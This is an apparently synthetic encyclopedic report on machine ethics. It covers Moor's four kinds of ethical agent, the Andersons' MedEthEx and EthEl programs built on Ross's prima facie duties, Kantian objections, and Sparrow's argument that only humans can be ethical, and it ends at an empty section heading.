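# Machine ethics: whether ethics for machines differs in kind from ethics for humans

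## What machine ethics is and the questions it raises

Machine ethics studies whether machines can make ethically significant decisions and how they should make them. Suppose a care robot brings medication to a patient, a competent adult, and she refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, ask again later, or call her doctor. Pestering her or reporting her too soon intrudes on her choice, but leaving her alone may let her come to harm if the drug is important. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a humanoid robot called Nao to handle roughly this situation. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes it as the first robot, as far as the Andersons knew, whose actions depended on an ethical principle.

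Nurses face the same choice, and there is already an ethics for nurses. Philosophers disagree about whether the robot's ethics is human ethics applied to a new agent or something different in kind.

### Ethics for machines and ethics for their users

Much writing about computers and ethics concerns human conduct, such as who may collect personal data or who answers for a biased hiring program. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics* (2011), treat this as applied human ethics, in which the machine is a tool and people are responsible for using it properly. Their own subject is the ethics of machines that run for long stretches without anyone steering them. They contrast an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which somebody pushes around the room, with a robotic one that moves around by itself. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics*, makes the same distinction between AI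 systems as objects, which people make and use, and AI systems as subjects, for which the ethics is meant.

Machine ethics is easier to separate from the ethics of using machines in principle than in a particular machine. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a reminder robot that asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, has her show it the empty pillbox, and then lectures her on the importance of taking it. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that she knows. Whether the relative may watch is a question about how people use machines. The lecture is a matter for machine ethics if the robot selects it from several possible responses. If a programmer scripted it, the fault seems to be the programmer's. Much of the disagreement about the field is over how far a machine can go beyond what its programmers scripted.

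### Where the field came from

The idea of machine ethics started in fiction. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop 1987) recounts that Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940 because he was tired of plots in which robots existed only to destroy their creators. He imagined robots as engineered products with safeguards imprinted on their brains. In a 1942 story, he gave them three laws. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two. These laws work badly as a practical ethics. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor points out that the first law, applied thoroughly, might oblige a household robot to roam the world preventing harm to strangers, or to obstruct its owner's plans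 because they carried some risk.

Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers mean them to, so people should think about those values openly. In *A Light Introduction to Machine Ethics*, Kugelmass (2023) identifies Waldrop's call for "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov as the discipline's first statement. The first research publications came later, in the early 2000s, according to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which still describes the wider ethics of AI as a very young discipline.

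In 2005 the AAAI, the main American association for AI research, held a symposium on machine ethics. Its papers included one on a mobile robot built on utilitarianism (the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences) and another on whether moral thinking depends on general principles or on particular cases (AAAI, 2005). *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) reported that the meeting brought computer scientists and philosophers together to clarify what the new field was and to compare ways of building an ethical machine. *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, and the Andersons' 2011 collection then made the field recognisable to outsiders. Work on AI alignment has since taken up some of the same ambition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts to match a superintelligent system's values to human ones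 at the design stage as being in the spirit of machine ethics.

### Moor's four kinds of agent

In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, Moor (2006) distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent, and most of the field uses his vocabulary.

An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robot jockey, which reduced the demand for child riders in Qatar's camel races.

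An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right sum because its engineers designed it to, and it has no representation of honesty to consult.

An *explicit ethical agent* represents and applies ethical principles, and can find a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Asimov's robots are the fictional model for such an agent. Moor, as Anderson and Anderson relay, compares it to a chess program, which represents the position on the board, identifies the legal moves, and rates each by how much it helps achieve checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would represent the situation, list the actions open to it, and rate each by some ethical theory.

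A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements and has the features usually credited to people: consciousness, free will, and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor's scheme uses "ethical" to classify machines, not to praise them. He counts a home computer that a virus has made send spam as an implicit *unethical* agent, with its vice built in. He recommends that researchers aim for explicit agents, because implicit ones are too modest a goal and the work can proceed without settling whether a machine could become a full agent. An explicit agent, he says, could act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it.

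*The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) argues that the weaker "agents" in Moor's scheme are not agents at all, and that the right line to draw is the one Moor wanted to avoid, between humans and everything else. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree. The scheme nevertheless remains in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators working under the European Union's AI Act.

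### Where language models fit

Moor wrote when "programming" a machine mostly meant writing instructions for it, though he allowed that a neural network might acquire ethical insight through training. The present debate centres on large language models, which are trained neural networks. Such a network is in effect a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers train it by having it repeatedly predict what comes next in text from an enormous collection. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the values slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. The trained model can continue almost any text, including a philosophical discussion or a stream of abuse.

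Post-training then shapes the model's conduct. Developers typically train it further on sample answers of the sort they want. Then the model produces many answers of its own, and people or other models score them, sometimes against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). The algorithm adjusts the network's numerical values again to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers may write principles to guide the scoring, but they do not enter a rule about patients' refusals into the network as a line of code.

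Such a system fits Moor's scheme awkwardly. Given the medication case, a language model can write a paragraph about autonomy and harm that would pass in a textbook, so it looks like an explicit ethical agent. But other people's scoring shaped its conduct, which makes it look like an implicit one, as the cash machine is. Anderson and Anderson reported in 2011 that some critics already placed neural networks that learn ethics in a grey area between the two categories. The principles a system states are, on their own, little evidence of which category it belongs to, because it could state a principle that played no part in producing its answer.

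### Terms from moral philosophy

Normative ethics is the study of which acts are right and why. Two people disagree in normative ethics if one wants the robot to do whatever produces the most well-being and the other puts the patient's right to refuse above her health. Metaethics is the study of whether moral judgements can be true, what would make them true, and how anyone could know. People who agree that the robot should back off can still disagree in metaethics about whether there is a moral fact for a machine to know.

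A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be judged for it, while a moral patient is a being whose interests count when others act. An infant is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Whether a machine could be an agent without being a patient is disputed. Steve Torrance, as summarised by Anderson and Anderson, argues that both require sentience and that only organic beings are genuinely sentient. Susan Leigh Anderson raises the practical side of the issue. A program that advises people on how to treat one another can ignore its own status, but a machine that governs its own behaviour by moral principles has to account for whether its own interests count.

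### Three questions

Whether machine ethics differs in kind from human ethics is at least three questions. The first, about capacity, is whether a machine can be ethical at all or can only behave as an ethical being would. The second, about content, is whether the right norms for a machine are the same as those for people. The third, about discipline, is whether the study of these matters should be its own field or a branch of moral philosophy or engineering.

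A difference in kind is a matter of capacity and content, and the phrase is loose enough to need fixing. There are three possibilities.

- Machines fall under different basic principles from people. This is a difference in kind.
- Machines fall under the same basic principles, which give them different duties because their circumstances differ. This is not a difference in kind. A surgeon and a bus driver have different duties too.
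- Ethics does not apply to machines at all, and every moral question about one is a question about the people who build or use it. This is also a difference in kind.

The medication case shows how easily the first two get confused. Suppose a nurse may reasonably sit with the patient and talk it over, while the robot ought to call the doctor sooner. Both verdicts could follow from one principle, that whoever cannot judge how serious a refusal is should fetch someone who can, because the robot reads faces poorly. A rough test is to imagine a human with the robot's information, powers and limits, and see whether the robot's verdict would apply to that person too. If it would, the difference between the nurse and the robot came from their circumstances.

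The test is harder to apply when the relevant circumstance is being a machine. Asimov's laws rank a robot's survival below any human order. In his story "The Bicentennial Man", which Scientific American cites against the laws, bullies order a robot to dismantle himself, and the laws do not let him refuse. No ordinary human ethics ranks a person that low. But if the robot has no interests that dismantling could damage, the ranking may need no special principle, because morality gives weight to beings that can be harmed. If the robot does have such interests and must obey anyway, the principle is different. So part of the dispute over content depends on whether machines can be moral patients.

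Opinion surveys do not resolve the difficulty. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki, Kunnari and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which a total of 2,150 participants read about a doctor ordering a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants accepted forced medication more readily from a human nurse than from a robot. These results describe people's attitudes, which may be mistaken. Even if the attitudes are correct, the results fit either of the first two possibilities. Participants may have held the robot to a separate principle, or they may have applied the same principle to both nurses, for example that only someone who can tell when to stop may use force, and doubted that the robot could tell.

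Answering one of the three questions leaves the others largely open. Moor imagines a robot perfectly competent to decide what somebody should have for her next meal, and remarks that she would still, with good reason, want to decide for herself. The robot's capacity to decide therefore does not settle what it may do, and the norm that restrains it here is the same one that restrains other people. Someone who thinks that no machine can be ethical must still say what the care robot ought to do when the patient pushes the cup away, even if the obligation then falls on its designers. They might give it a nurse's norms, or much stricter ones.

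Conversely, two people could agree that the nurse's norms are right for the robot but disagree about whether it could ever follow them or only act in ways that match them. The questions are connected in one respect. If ethics does not apply to machines at all, then machines have no norms of their own, and the only norms left to debate are those for their makers.

Whether machine ethics is a separate discipline is still in dispute, and the case for it has to rest on more than the novelty of the machines. Medical ethics has its own journals and specialists even though it largely applies general moral principles to hospitals, so a field can be separate without having its own principles. And if machines did turn out to need new principles, moral philosophers might work them out without founding a new field.

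## The view that machines need the same ethics, made explicit

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson hold that a care robot should follow the same ethics as a human nurse. What a nurse ought to do when a patient refuses medication depends on the patient's right to decide, the harm she risks by refusing and the good the drug would do her. These considerations matter just as much when a robot brings the medication. But a nurse can weigh them without being able to explain how, whereas a programmer has to specify how to weigh them or write a program that can learn this from examples. On this view, machine ethics mostly consists of making an existing ethics precise enough for a machine to follow.

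### What a machine needs in order to act rightly

Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Machine Metaethics*, ask whether ethics is computable, whether there is one correct theory to implement, and whether that theory has to cover every dilemma. They think a machine can compute what is right to the extent that ethicists agree on it, and they regard a complete theory as something to work towards. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson adds that her view that ethics is computable does not commit her to thinking that all thought is, and she gives artistic ideas as a possible exception.

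One objection is that machines cannot be moral agents because they have no consciousness, free will or feelings. The Andersons reply that this confuses doing the right thing with being responsible for it. If a machine stops giving reminders to a patient who has made an informed choice, and cites her right to choose as its reason, it has done the right thing and justified it. Free will and intention bear on the separate question of whether the machine could be blamed if it had kept reminding her.

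They also say that people usually need to have felt distress themselves to take someone else's seriously, but that a machine might give suffering its proper weight in a decision without feeling anything. They add that strong emotion often stops people from doing what they know to be right.

The justification has to come from a principle that the machine represents, so the Andersons aim for explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense. A machine with only a stock of correct responses could not explain any of them, and it would have no basis for choosing a response in a situation its designers had not foreseen.

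They also think machines might behave better than people do. People favour themselves and those close to them, perhaps because of evolution, and they seldom consider every action open to them. A designer could build a machine that lacks this favouritism and checks every option. Susan Leigh Anderson complains in the 2021 interview that AI researchers are too keen to reproduce human cognition and even human values, when "we are not ideal beings". Michael Anderson expects machine ethics to lead to consistent treatment of like cases.

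This part of the argument holds only for machines deliberately made impartial, and the Andersons do not claim it holds for other AI systems. They doubt that anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from a system trained on unvetted data. Consistency also does not help if the principle is wrong, because the machine will then be wrong every time. Still, the argument gives machines no new norms, since the Andersons want them to do better than people by standards that ethicists already apply to people.

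### Moral arithmetic

The easiest ethical theory to program is hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Jeremy Bentham, who helped to create the theory, thought of it as arithmetic, and the Andersons' algorithm takes him at his word:

Total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × duration × probability

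Intensity runs from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and duration might be measured in days. The algorithm computes the total for each possible action and selects the action with the highest total.

Suppose the algorithm is choosing between two actions. Action A has an even chance of giving one person great pleasure for three days, which contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, and is certain to cause someone else mild displeasure for a day, which contributes −1 × 1 × 1 = −1, for a total of 2. Action B affects one person, who has a 90% chance of getting two days of mild pleasure. Its total is 1 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the algorithm selects A.

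Small changes to the inputs alter the result. If B's pleasure were certain, both totals would be 2, and the two actions would be equally right on this theory. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a simplified program called Jeremy that asks the user for the amount of pleasure and its likelihood, but not separately for its duration. It counts "very likely" as 0.8, "somewhat likely" as 0.5 and "not very likely" as 0.2. If the user enters only the intensities from the example, A scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, B scores 0.8, and the program recommends B. Both calculations use the same theory, so the recommendation depends partly on what the programmer decided to ask.

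A is certain to make someone worse off, while B harms nobody. A might still be the right choice, since people often accept small harms to others for the sake of larger benefits, but it needs a justification that B does not. Even with better inputs, the algorithm cannot represent this difference, because it subtracts the harm to one person from the expected pleasure of another as if both belonged to the same person. With larger numbers, the same calculation permits killing one person to save five, which Anderson and colleagues give as the reason most ethicists reject the theory. The calculation also leaves out what people deserve, because that depends on what they did in the past and the calculation covers only the future.

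### Ross's duties

The Andersons therefore turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, whose theory dates from 1930. Ross thought that no single principle captures morality. There are several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it. As Anderson and colleagues list them, they are:

- fidelity, or keeping promises and agreements
- reparation, or making amends for wrongs one has done
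- gratitude, or returning favours
- justice, or treating people as they deserve
- beneficence, or doing the most good
- nonmaleficence, or causing the least harm
- self-improvement, or developing one's own abilities

Beneficence and nonmaleficence split the utilitarian principle into two duties, and the duty not to harm is the stronger. The certain harm in A therefore counts against it separately and with extra weight.

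Ross did not supply a method for deciding between conflicting duties. Anderson and Anderson (2009), in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, imagine that you have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend rings to say that her car has broken down, and reminds you that you owe her a favour. You have a duty of fidelity to your parents, a duty of gratitude to your friend, and a duty of beneficence to both. Ross would tell you to use your intuition. A machine has no intuition to use, and the Andersons think this is poor advice for people too, since they may have no clear intuition or may judge whichever duty suits them to be the weightiest.

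### Learning a principle from experts

They had a computer work out the missing principle from cases on which experts agree. The method follows John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which one generalises from judgements about particular cases, tests the generalisation on further cases, and revises it where it fails.

Anderson and colleagues tried this in medicine, where they thought ethicists agreed more than elsewhere. Their program, MedEthEx, advises health-care workers on one kind of dilemma, which is whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of a treatment they recommended or try again to change the patient's mind. They made it an adviser because a human user could then supply the facts and make the final decision.

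Two of the three duties at stake, nonmaleficence and beneficence, come from Ross's list. The third, respect for the patient's autonomy, comes from a standard work on biomedical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A patient's refusal is fully autonomous if she understands her situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal influences such as pain, medication or irrational fear.

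Each of the two actions gets a score for each duty. For nonmaleficence, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably let severe harm happen. Scores of +1 and −1 mean the same for lesser harm, and 0 means harm is not an issue. Beneficence has the same scale for improvements in the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again scores −1, accepting a refusal that seems less than fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous one scores +2.

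The program compares the two actions by subtracting one set of scores from the other. It learned from four cases. The table gives the correct action's score on each duty minus the alternative's.

| Refusal | Correct action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with long-standing religious objections refuses an antibiotic and will probably die | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
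| A patient refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of a false rumour about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he is free of cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| A patient refuses safe surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

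Anderson and colleagues reject as too crude the obvious way to combine such numbers, which is to give each duty a fixed weight and add up the results. Their own cases support them. Let n, b and a be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3a to be greater than 4n + 4b. The chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b to be greater than 2a, so 4n + 4b must be greater than 4a. Together they require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has any positive weight. Any fixed weight therefore understates how much it matters whether a refusal is fully or only nearly autonomous.

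They used inductive logic programming instead, a technique that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. The four correct answers were the positive examples, and the same four with the actions swapped were the negative ones. The search began with the rule that every action is preferable to every other, which is plainly too generous, and tightened it until the negative examples no longer fitted. In the result, one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds for the differences:

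- autonomy is at least 3
- nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2
- beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2

Under this principle, the health-care worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. Otherwise she should accept it. The Andersons believe that nobody had stated the principle before, though ethicists' judgements implied it.

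Anderson and Anderson report that there are 18 possible cases of this dilemma and that the principle gives the right answer in the 14 the program had not seen. In one of them, the patient with religious objections risks only minor complications. Accepting his refusal gives differences of −2, −2 and +3, so it meets the first condition.

Predicting 14 cases from four is a real result, but a smaller one than it sounds. The 18 cases combine two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of benefit. If the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one when less is at stake, and this settles eight of the 14. Similar reasoning from the other training cases settles four more. The program did not have to learn this kind of inference, because every rule it could learn was a set of minimum differences, and a case that exceeds a minimum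 also meets it. The training cases did not settle the remaining two. In both, the refusal was not fully autonomous and would lead to harm but no loss of benefit, and the program correctly guessed that the doctor should try again.

The principle also fits awkwardly with Ross, because within this dilemma the duty to respect a fully autonomous refusal is never outweighed. The refusal is fully autonomous in nine of the 18 cases, and accepting it is correct in all nine. Yet the only alternative to accepting is to raise the subject again, not to force treatment, and a doctor may arguably ask a dying man once more whether he is sure.

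### The principle and the care robot

The medication case that opens this report is close to the one MedEthEx handles, and Anderson and Anderson reused MedEthEx's principle for it in a second program, EthEl. EthEl decides when to remind a patient to take a drug and when to report a refusal to an overseer instead of reminding the patient again.

Under the principle, what the robot should do depends on why the patient refuses and what she stands to lose. If she understands what the drug is for, nobody is pressing her, and she has decided that she would rather live without its side effects, the robot should accept her refusal, even if she will become seriously ill. She might instead refuse because she has mistaken the tablet for another one that made her sick last week. In that case, the robot should call the doctor if missing the tablet would do her any harm. If the tablet is a vitamin that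 would do her only a little good, the robot should still accept her refusal.

For EthEl, a doctor enters the time for the dose and estimates the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, how many hours that harm would take to develop, and the same two figures for the lost benefit. As the hours pass, the program raises the scores for harm and lost benefit. When they are high enough to make a reminder preferable under the principle, the robot gives one. If the patient ignores it and the scores keep rising, the robot notifies the doctor.

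None of these estimates concerns the patient's reasons. But the principle forbids challenging a fully autonomous refusal, however serious the harm, so a robot that always reports once the harm is serious enough must be treating every refusal as less than fully autonomous. That could be sensible caution in a machine that cannot judge someone's state of mind. It also means that whoever set up the robot, rather than the robot, has decided in advance whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which is the question that decides the case.

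### Agency and morality by function

The Andersons focus on what a machine does rather than what it is. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders make this approach into a theory in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which one describes it, meaning the features one chooses to observe. At a given level, an agent must interact with its surroundings, change its own state without an outside stimulus, and change the rules by which its state changes. An agent that can also cause moral good or evil is a moral agent, even if it has no mind.

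At the level of a visitor to the ward, the care robot could meet all three conditions. It answers the patient, comes round at eight o'clock without anyone calling it, and approaches her differently after she has complained. At the level of the engineer who can read its program, it may no longer meet the third, because a fixed procedure produced the new behaviour. A sufficiently detailed account of a nurse's brain might make her agency disappear too, yet nobody concludes from this that nurses are not agents. The engineer's better information therefore does not by itself show that the visitor has been taken in.

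Floridi and Sanders separate accountability, which belongs to whatever is the source of a good or evil act, from responsibility, which involves intentions and blame. A harmful program can be accountable without being responsible, and the appropriate response is to repair, isolate or delete it. The harm is still wrong by the same standard that applies to people. But their definition of a moral agent is broad enough to include a rescue dog, and many people will think the term has then lost the meaning that made it interesting.

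In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen propose functional morality, a less ambitious and perhaps more useful idea. They classify machines by how independently the machines operate and how sensitive they are to morally relevant facts. A gun with a childproof catch is low on both. It has what Wallach and Allen call operational morality, meaning that its designers' values are built in. An autopilot has considerable independence but little moral sensitivity, while MedEthEx has the reverse. Functional morality is the large region between such devices and full moral agency, where a machine can itself assess and respond to some moral features of its situation.

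Allen explains the thinking behind this in an interview in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010). He says that utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat, and that anyone we harm has a prima facie moral claim against us, even though philosophers are drawn to harder cases. Most machines that were making harmful decisions could not take the harm into account. A machine could therefore become much more ethical before anyone had to settle which moral theory is true.

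This supports the Andersons' claim that the norms for machines are familiar, but it relaxes their requirement that the principles be explicit. A machine that reliably noticed and avoided harm would have some functional morality even if it could not give reasons for its actions.

### Whose consensus, and whose list of duties

MedEthEx took its correct answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflect a general consensus. The answers in the 14 remaining cases have the same basis, so the test shows that the program can extend a body of expert opinion to cases it has not seen, but not that the opinion is correct. If the experts shared a prejudice, the program would learn it.

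Anderson and Anderson give three replies to the worry that ethicists may not agree. First, people who deny that ethical questions have correct answers tend to focus on unsettled questions, such as abortion, and forget how much is settled, such as that slavery is wrong. Second, scoring a disputed case duty by duty may resolve it, or at least show exactly where people disagree. Third, machines should probably not act in areas where there is no consensus on how to behave.

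The last reply is the most practical, but Susan Leigh Anderson has since relaxed it. In the 2021 interview she says that she and Michael Anderson had, until recently, opposed letting machines act alone in life-and-death matters, because even ethicists disagree about them. She now makes an exception for driverless cars, because they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers and the public might accept them if they followed the majority's view about what to do when a death is unavoidable. She regards this as consistent with her earlier position, since human beings would still choose the rules. But the rules for cars would rest on majority opinion rather than the agreement of experts, which was the basis for the rules in the hospital. She defends relying on the majority on the grounds that public acceptance of the cars would save lives.

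Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki had wanted to rely on popular opinion from the start. In 2005, they proposed that household robots search the web for what people generally think of an action, arguing that imitating millions is safer than imitating a few. The Andersons suspected that users would want better-than-average conduct from a machine. Language models are closer in this respect to Rzepka and Araki's proposal than to MedEthEx, because they learn from the writing of millions before post-training adjusts them.

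People supplied the list of duties as well as the answers. They judged that three duties were relevant and that five levels were enough, and they defined each level. A case with some other morally important feature, such as the risk that a patient's refusal poses to her children, would get the same scores as an otherwise identical case without it.

Anderson and Anderson planned to deal with this by starting with a single assumption, that every dilemma involves at least one duty. The machine would then question ethicists about cases. If the ethicists gave different verdicts on two cases with identical scores, either the cases differed in a feature nobody had mentioned yet or the scale needed to be finer. This procedure is attractive because it uses contradictions in the data to find new duties, but it assumes that the ethicists are right both times. One of the verdicts could be a mistake,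 and a machine that always responded to a conflict by adding a duty would sometimes add one based on a mistake.

In the 2021 interview, Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos also object that a machine with a finite set of principles may fail to recognize that a situation is a moral one. Susan Leigh Anderson answers that it never has to, because anything that involves people can be done in better or worse ways, so its principles should govern everything it does. Michael Anderson adds that humans are finite too and make the same kind of error.

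Her answer addresses when to apply the principle, but someone still has to fill in the scores. MedEthEx's user must answer a series of questions, including whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous. The user needs moral judgement to decide, for instance, whether a lifelong fear of hospitals is an irrational influence or simply part of who the patient is. Whether rules could also replace that judgement is the problem of codifiability, which a later section discusses.

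### General limits

Miles Brundage argues more broadly in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it. His reasons are that ethics itself is full of conflict and disagreement, that any real computer has limited time and memory, and that the world is too complicated for a machine to foresee all the effects of its actions. He also argues that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society.

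Most of these limits apply to people as well, as Michael Anderson's remark about finite agents suggests. A nurse cannot foresee everything either, but still needs ethics. If anything, Brundage's argument supports the view that machine ethics is continuous with human ethics, since machines and people face the same difficulties. It undermines the hope that machines could be certified as good when people are only fairly good. This is a problem for the Andersons, who reject systems trained on unvetted data because those systems come with no guarantee. They can fairly claim that a principle with four conditions is easier to inspect than a neural network, but inspecting the principle does not check the scores that somebody feeds into it.

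*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* surveys the arguments on both sides and reaches a similarly mixed view. It finds good prima facie reasons to pursue the field, including that it could improve the ethical alignment of people as well as machines, but weighs them against the risks.

### The Kantian objection

A different criticism is that some ethical theories may forbid building the machines that would follow them. It concerns Kant's ethics, which looks promising for a programmer because it offers a test. One asks whether one could will that everybody act on the principle behind an intended action. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three ways a computer might run this test. The computer could deduce duties directly from facts, use a logic that allows for exceptions, as common sense does, or treat moral deliberation as revising a set of existing beliefs.

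Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that a machine of this kind would be contrary to Kant's ethics. White sets out the argument as a dilemma in *Autonomous Reboot*. For Kant, a moral agent is rational and free. A machine whose program determines everything it does is not free, so it is not a Kantian moral agent, however well it behaves. If engineers did manage to build a free one, they would have made a rational being in order to use it, and Kant forbids treating rational beings merely as means. They would also owe it the respect and rights of a person, which Tonkens assumes machine ethicists do not want to grant.

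In *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?*, Anthony Beavers reaches a related conclusion. On Kant's account, the moral law is an "ought" only for a being that can disobey it. A genuinely moral robot would therefore have to be capable of immorality, and Beavers argues that we cannot morally want such a robot, only one that simulates moral behaviour.

White accepts that a free machine could act badly, but he maintains that engineers would not violate Kant's principle by creating autonomous machines. He even argues that they have a duty to create them, and that the right kind of machine should have human rights. He compares engineers with parents, who are responsible for how they raise their children. The comparison helps answer the charge that engineers would be using the machine merely as a means, since parents often have children partly for their own reasons and wrong the child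 only if no other reasons count. It helps less with a care robot that someone orders for a hospital ward and can return if it is unsatisfactory.

The Andersons can avoid the dilemma. They design machines to follow a theory like Ross's, not Kant's, and have never claimed to be building full ethical agents. Susan Leigh Anderson says in the 2021 interview that until machines show the qualities of such agents, nobody has to worry about respecting their autonomy, and designers may properly build them to serve people. This seems enough to answer Tonkens, because his objection applies only to machines free in Kant's sense.

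When the Andersons argue that a machine should have explicit principles, they appeal to Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it. They count their machines as acting from duty because these consult a principle before acting. But for Kant, acting from duty means doing what is right because it is right, when one was free to do otherwise. A machine that cannot depart from its principle does not meet that condition, even if it can state the principle perfectly.

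## The view that only humans can be ethical

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson hold that a care robot acts rightly if it does the right thing and can cite the principle that makes it right. Several philosophers think that a machine could meet this standard every time and still not be doing ethics. If they are correct, ethics does not apply to machines at all. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow argues from the nature of ethics, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Others argue from the nature of agency, claiming that machines lack feelings, intentions or a will of their own.

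### Adam's decision

Sparrow compares three people who each act on someone else's advice.

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack spent his career defending utilitarianism but often put his own family first, and he left no instructions. Adam loves his father and is torn. Then a friend tells him about an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. It reproduces the advice of an expert panel very accurately. Adam enters the details, does what the app suggests, and sleeps well.

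Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. He struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app that an accountant recommended. Charles's car is making a funny noise, so he takes it to a garage that a friend trusts and does what the engineer there tells him.

Brian and Charles behave sensibly, but Sparrow considers Adam foolish because he thinks shallowly about a decision that needs deep thought. If the mortgage app makes a mistake, Brian can tell himself that he relied on the best advice available. Adam can't console himself that way if he comes to believe that his father should have lived, because his remorse will be about what he decided, whatever the app told him.

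Sparrow's argument from here runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it, and nobody else can take the decision for her.
2. The weight that moral advice deserves depends partly on the life and character of the person who gives it.
3. A machine has no life that could give its words this weight, and its decisions cannot matter to it as moral decisions matter to people. In particular, it makes no sense to suppose that it feels remorse.
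4. Machines therefore cannot be ethical, and the people who design and use them do all the ethics.

Under the first premise, moral answers can still be right or wrong. Adam cannot make his choice correct just by approving of it, and if every answer were as good as any other, he would have no dilemma. Sparrow's point is that someone else could do Brian's calculation for him, because whatever counts as a consideration for Brian counts equally for his accountant. In a moral decision, however, the way someone thinks is part of whether she gets it right. Tiredness can cause Brian to get a sum wrong. But if Adam keeps his father alive out of sentimentality, Sparrow, following Gaita, calls the sentimentality itself a way of being wrong, rather than the cause of a further mistake.

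The three cases differ in their stakes as well as their subject matter, since nobody's life depends on the mortgage. Sparrow reasonably answers that even if Charles's car might kill someone, anyone competent could answer the engineering question, but Charles would be morally responsible for driving it. A bigger problem is that Adam's mistake seems to lie in how he used the app. If he had phoned a panel of human ethicists, done what they said and slept well, he would have been just as shallow. Sparrow agrees that human advice also leaves the decision with Adam, so the case is an argument against handing a moral decision over to anyone, and not yet against machines in particular.

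Dane Leigh Gogoshin's reply, *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (2023), changes the story so that consulting a machine looks sensible. Hal is an AI that has spent so long with Adam that it knows him better than anyone else does and can predict most of his choices. Adam knew his father better than anyone else did, but he cannot decide, time is short, and tossing a coin seems flippant. So he asks Hal what he should do in light of his own values and his father's, and accepts that the responsibility is still his.

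In the revised case, Adam does not seem foolish. But Hal's advice is only as good as the values it reflects. If Adam tends to avoid painful decisions, Hal may well recommend whatever lets him avoid this one. Gogoshin accepts that a good adviser should point out what the other person has missed, and that Hal may have no values of its own to draw on. The revised case shows that someone can take a machine's advice about a parent's death without being shallow, but it does not show that the machine understands what is at stake.

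### Moral authority

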